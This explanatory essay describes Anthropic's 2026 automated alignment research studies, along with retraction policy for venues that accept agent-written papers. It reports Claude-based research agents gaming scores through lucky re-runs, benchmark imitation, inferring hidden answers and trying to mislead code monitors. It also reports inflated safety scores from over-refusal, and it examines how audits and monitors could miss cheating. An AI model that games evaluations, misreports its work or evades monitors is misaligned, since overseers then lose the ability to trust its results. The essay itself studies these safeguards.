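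Disclosure also helps the venue identify which agents' access to withdraw. Cutting off an agent's access stops it from submitting more papers, though it doesn't punish the agent. The ban has to cover every copy with the same model, instructions and operator, or it will stop only one account. Banning everyone who uses the model would be excessive unless the model is at fault. If most agents at the venue run on a few models, such a ban might also remove most of the honest authors.

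An agent's earlier papers need checking as well, as publishers learned with human fraud. One proven case may be even stronger evidence about an agent's other papers than about a person's, because copies of a system with the same instructions tend to repeat the same behaviour. Suppose a fifth of an agent's 200 accepted papers have the same fault. A careful check of 30 chosen at random would have a more than 99.8% chance of finding at least one faulty paper, and the venue could then examine the rest. If all 30 are sound, the fault could still affect nearly 10% of the 200, so the most influential papers should be checked anyway.

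The venue then has to decide what to retract. Taylor & Francis's retraction of the paper with the hidden instruction didn't show that the findings were false. The venue should state in a retraction notice whether the review, the data or both were unsound, because researchers need to know whether they can still use the result. If only the review was compromised, the venue could have new reviewers assess the paper.

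Later work may depend on a retracted result. If each paper supports three others, a false finding will have affected 120 papers after four rounds (3 + 9 + 27 + 81). Four rounds might take human researchers several years, but research agents could complete them in weeks, possibly before anybody notices the original error.

A list of the papers that cite a retracted paper is only a starting point for finding work that depends on it, because some cite it only in passing and other papers may use its data without citing it. Research agents could make this work easier to trace by recording every dataset, piece of code and earlier finding that each paper relies on. The venue could then rerun the affected analyses without the retracted result to see which conclusions still hold. For theoretical arguments, someone would have to judge whether the conclusion still follows.

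If papers become training data, as Mirror's founders want, retracting a paper won't undo its effect on models already trained on it. An AI reviewer that had learned a false finding could keep approving papers that rely on it. To prevent this, developers would need to remove retracted papers from future training sets and test whether existing models still repeat the false findings.

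## What happened in Anthropic's automated alignment research

Anthropic combined several of the safeguards discussed so far in one system of research agents and published how often it caught the agents cheating. In two 2026 studies, agents based on its model Claude invented and tested ways to make other AI models behave better. The agents weren't writing for a journal, but in the later study other AI systems checked their plans, code and results, and a few agents tried to get around the checks.

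*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes this later study, from August. An earlier version made a stronger claim in its title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

### How the August system worked

The study covered ten alignment failures, which are ways a model can misbehave. They included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong) and obeying prompt injections. For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model that had the problem and three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, that measure it. Five research agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then searched for a training method that would fix it:

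1. **Read earlier work.** Four other agents surveyed the literature and wrote a shared guide to existing methods.
2. **Write a short paper.** Each of the five agents chose a method and explained how it worked, why it should help and what data it would use. The system froze the paper before the agent saw any results.
3. **Check the code.** An AI monitor read the code and approved it only if it followed three rules. The method couldn't copy behaviour from the agent or another leading model, use benchmark data in any form, or have a larger model generate its training data.
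4. **Compare the paper with the code.** Another monitor rejected the method if the code did something materially different, or if the paper left out a detail that a reader would need to repeat the work.
5. **Train the model.** The approved code ran for about 30 minutes on one processor. The approval covered only that exact code, so any edit required a new check.
6. **Score the model.** A separate evaluator tested the trained model. It refused to score any method without approval.
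7. **Share the result.** The score and code went onto a forum and a leaderboard that all five agents could read. Each agent then began again, for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving.

The evaluator measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed on each benchmark:

closed share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half the gap. The evaluator then took the geometric mean of these shares across the four benchmarks, multiplying them together and taking the fourth root. If a method closes 0.3 of the gap on all four, and the agent then finds a trick that raises one of them to 0.9, the ordinary average rises from 0.30 to 0.45, but the geometric mean rises only to 0.39. If any benchmark doesn't improve at all, the score is zero.

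The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also outscored ideas from 28 human safety researchers on all seven failures the humans worked on, although the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas.

### The human versions of these safeguards

Each safeguard has a counterpart in human research or business:

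| Part of the system | Human counterpart | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Paper frozen before the results | Preregistration | Changing the explanation to fit the result |
| Monitors that read the code | Code review | Breaking the rules or describing a different method |
| Separate evaluator | Separation of duties | Reporting a false score |
| Held-out benchmark | Blinded testing | Tuning the method to the final test |
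| Scan of each agent's full record | Later audit | Hiding what the earlier checks missed |

Scientists preregister a study by recording their plan before they collect data. The agents did this for every attempt, but each team made roughly 150 attempts and could see how the earlier ones had scored. Preregistration therefore didn't stop an agent from trying one method after another until something worked. The leaderboard partly made up for this by keeping failures visible, which a human author can leave out.

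Software companies commonly have a colleague read new code before anyone uses it. If approval covers only the exact code reviewed, an agent can't get a harmless version approved and then run another. A journal reviewer who receives code usually can't tell whether it produced the results.

Anthropic's agents handed over a trained model and never reported a score of their own, so they could not invent one. This is an example of separation of duties, a principle from accounting that the person who makes payments shouldn't also check the books. The precaution seems well justified, because on one task set by Huang and colleagues, every participating model built its own evaluation and graded itself.

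The agents knew which benchmarks they were trying to improve on but never saw the questions. The held-out data belonged to a separate user account, and the operating system blocked the agents from reading it, so the blinding didn't depend on them obeying an instruction not to look. The evaluator returned only overall scores.

For the audit, Claude Sonnet 5 read each agent's record in sections, including its written reasoning, and rated how suspicious each section was from 1 to 5. One rating of 4 or higher flagged the whole record. Claude Opus 4.8 then read each flagged record in full to decide whether the agent had cheated.

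Using the highest section rating makes it harder to hide one bad step in a long record, but it also causes more false alarms. If an innocent section had a 1% chance of a high rating, a record with 50 innocent sections would have about a 40% chance of a false flag. The second reading should clear most of these.

Reading the whole record also matters because cheating often starts late. Huang and colleagues looked for the first sign of cheating in 57 records and could identify it in 51 of them. The median first sign came 71% of the way through the record. People investigating a human scientist can ask for notebooks, but they have nothing like an agent's step-by-step reasoning.

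### What the audit caught

The audit confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. It counted an attempt even if a monitor had blocked it or the agent had given up, so many of the 39 may have achieved nothing. Chen and colleagues sort them into three kinds:

| Kind of cheating | Methods | Share of the 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score | 26 | 67% |
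| Making training data that imitated a benchmark's format | 10 | 26% |
| Trying to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan | 8 | 21% |

These add up to 44 because some attempts were of more than one kind.

Re-running a model is like resubmitting a paper until it gets a lucky score. It is the mildest of the three behaviors because the method itself may be sound. Imitating a benchmark's format is worse because the model may learn to do well on that kind of question without behaving better elsewhere. The agents that tried to mislead the reviewer planned to present something the rules banned as if it were allowed.

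Only one of the 39 cheating attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked. None of them became a method that the researchers reported.

This is reassuring, but the numbers are small. The ten leaderboards had 30 top-three places in total. If cheating made no difference to a method's rank, about 0.7 of the 39 would have landed in those places by chance, so finding one there is roughly what we would expect. There would also be a 78% chance that none of the ten winners had cheated. These results are consistent with cheating having gained little, but they can't rule out a modest advantage.

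The system could probably prevent most of the re-runs. It already ties each approval to exact code, so the evaluator could detect when it had scored a method before and average the scores. An agent could get around this by making a trivial change to the code, but it would then need a new approval, and the monitor could compare the two versions.

Even if no agent cheated, the winning score was probably somewhat too high, because it was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore ran a further test with Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour and another judges the answers. They used held-out scores to choose which leading methods to test and didn't use the Petri results to choose anything, so luck in picking the winner couldn't inflate the Petri results. Models trained with the chosen methods did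 better than the untrained models on almost every failure.

### Why persuading the reviewer gained little

In Anthropic's system, the monitor's approval only allowed a method to run, whereas approval from conference reviewers gets a paper accepted. The evaluator tested the trained model without reading the paper, so a persuasive description couldn't raise the score. An agent that had misled the monitor still needed a method that improved every benchmark.

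A banned method could have helped with that, but the scoring limited the benefit. Imitating one benchmark would raise the score on that benchmark much more than it would raise the geometric mean, and it might not help at all on the held-out benchmark. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

The code monitor was still necessary because some forbidden methods do improve the target model. If a Claude agent secretly wrote the training answers itself, the small target model might become safer by copying a much stronger one, and it could pass every test, including the held-out one. The researchers would then credit the training method with an improvement that came from Claude. The evaluator couldn't detect this because it had access only to the finished model.

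The scores were also open to persuasion in theory, because a language model grades the answers on some benchmarks and an agent could train a model to write answers that manipulate the grader. The audit looked for this, and none of the confirmed attempts were of this kind. Still, the claim in the study's first version that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works was an overstatement. The current version refers more carefully to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations".

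### How agents gamed the April study

Anthropic's earlier study had fewer barriers, and the agents found several ways around them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work out how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model represents people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

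A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The researchers removed the correct answers from the agents' computers. The agents sent their predictions to a remote scoring service, as often as they liked, and got a score back. They gamed this arrangement in several ways:

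- They found shortcuts in the data. For example, the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so a model could ignore its teacher and choose that.
- They trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result.
- They used the scores they got back to work out some of the hidden answers.
- When the task was to predict whether a piece of code was correct, they ran the code and tested it instead.

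None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and still gamed the score.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that had gamed the tasks. It concludes that automated research needs evaluations the agents can't tamper with, and people who inspect both the results and the methods.

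The August system blocked some of these ways to cheat. Agents submitted a whole trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could no longer change one answer and see how the score changed. The monitors also had to approve the code before it ran. But agents could still try for a lucky score, and that made up two thirds of the cheating the audit confirmed.

The two studies can't show whether the new safeguards caused August's low rate. The April study describes the tricks without giving a rate for them, and the later study used a newer model and different tasks.

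The April study also shows why the choice of held-out data matters. Wen and colleagues held out harder maths and coding questions to check whether methods generalised, but methods that exploited shortcuts also passed. The researchers therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets. In August, the held-out data came from a different benchmark for eight of the ten failures. For power seeking and privacy violation, it came from a separate part of a benchmark the agents had already optimised for, so those two results deserve slightly less confidence.

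Even methods developed without cheating may fail on other tasks or models. The best April method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter still about twice the human baseline. But when Anthropic tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

### How far to trust the 2.4% figure

The audit caught cheating in 2.4% of methods, but the true rate could be higher. It would be 4.9% if the audit caught half of the cheating, and 24% if it caught a tenth. Planting known examples of cheating in some records would give a rough estimate of how much the audit misses.

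Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the audit caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal it in its written reasoning. It warns that future models may not do so. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection. Like the trap at ICML, the audit may therefore have caught mainly careless offenders. An agent that tried harder to raise its score might manipulate the evaluation itself without revealing this in its written reasoning.

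Another weakness is that Claude Opus 4.8 was the researcher, the monitor that checked the code and the auditor that made the final decision on each flagged record. If it doesn't classify a shortcut as cheating, it could take the shortcut as researcher, approve it as monitor and clear it as auditor. Other Claude models did the first scan of the records and ran the Petri tests, so any blind spots the models share could affect those checks too.

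The benchmarks with fixed scoring rules offer some protection, because a wrong answer loses points regardless of Claude's judgment. But they test the trained model's behavior, so they don't show whether the agent followed the rules. Anthropic has published the system's code, so an outside group could repeat the runs with another developer's model as the auditor.

The type of task probably matters even more. Huang and colleagues gave 17 models 38 research tasks without telling them to cheat. The models gamed the score in 2.9% of attempts at narrow tasks, which required a specific output such as a working program, and in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks. The type of task explained much more of the variation than the choice of model did.

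The August study is closer to the narrow tasks, and its 2.4% cheating rate is close to theirs. The two studies define cheating differently, so the match may be a coincidence. It would be a mistake to assume that an agent that cheats 2.4% of the time in the August study would cheat as rarely in open-ended research. At a rate of 30.5%, the 1,601 methods would have included nearly 490 cases.

### Problems that no agent had to hide

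A method can pass every check without cheating and still make a model worse. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but its tests were so small that only a loss of more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points counted as clear. All ten reported methods passed, although all ten made the models worse at following detailed instructions, five by between 9.5 and 12 points. Chen and colleagues accept that the check rules out a collapse but not a smaller loss.

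The researchers saw a stronger version of this problem when they had 12 agents work for a week on ten failures at once in a larger model, with 32 billion parameters. An easy way to make a model look safer is to make it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers expected this and rejected any method that significantly increased refusals of harmless requests. The highest-scoring method scored 48.0 but failed this check, and the best method that passed scored 21.6. Excessive refusals contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections.

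Without that check, the winner would have been a much less helpful model, even if every agent had followed the rules and described its method accurately. The researchers avoided this because they had anticipated the problem, but they had not anticipated the tricks in April. Research without clear benchmarks, where Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to go unnoticed, may have no score to attach such a check to.

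Anthropic also tried the system on an early version of Opus 4.8, one of its commercial models. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, spent about 60 hours improving it and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Petri was the only test in the main study that played no part in choosing the methods, but in this trial the agent optimised for the Petri score directly. The score is therefore weaker evidence here that the model will behave well in situations the agent never trained it for.
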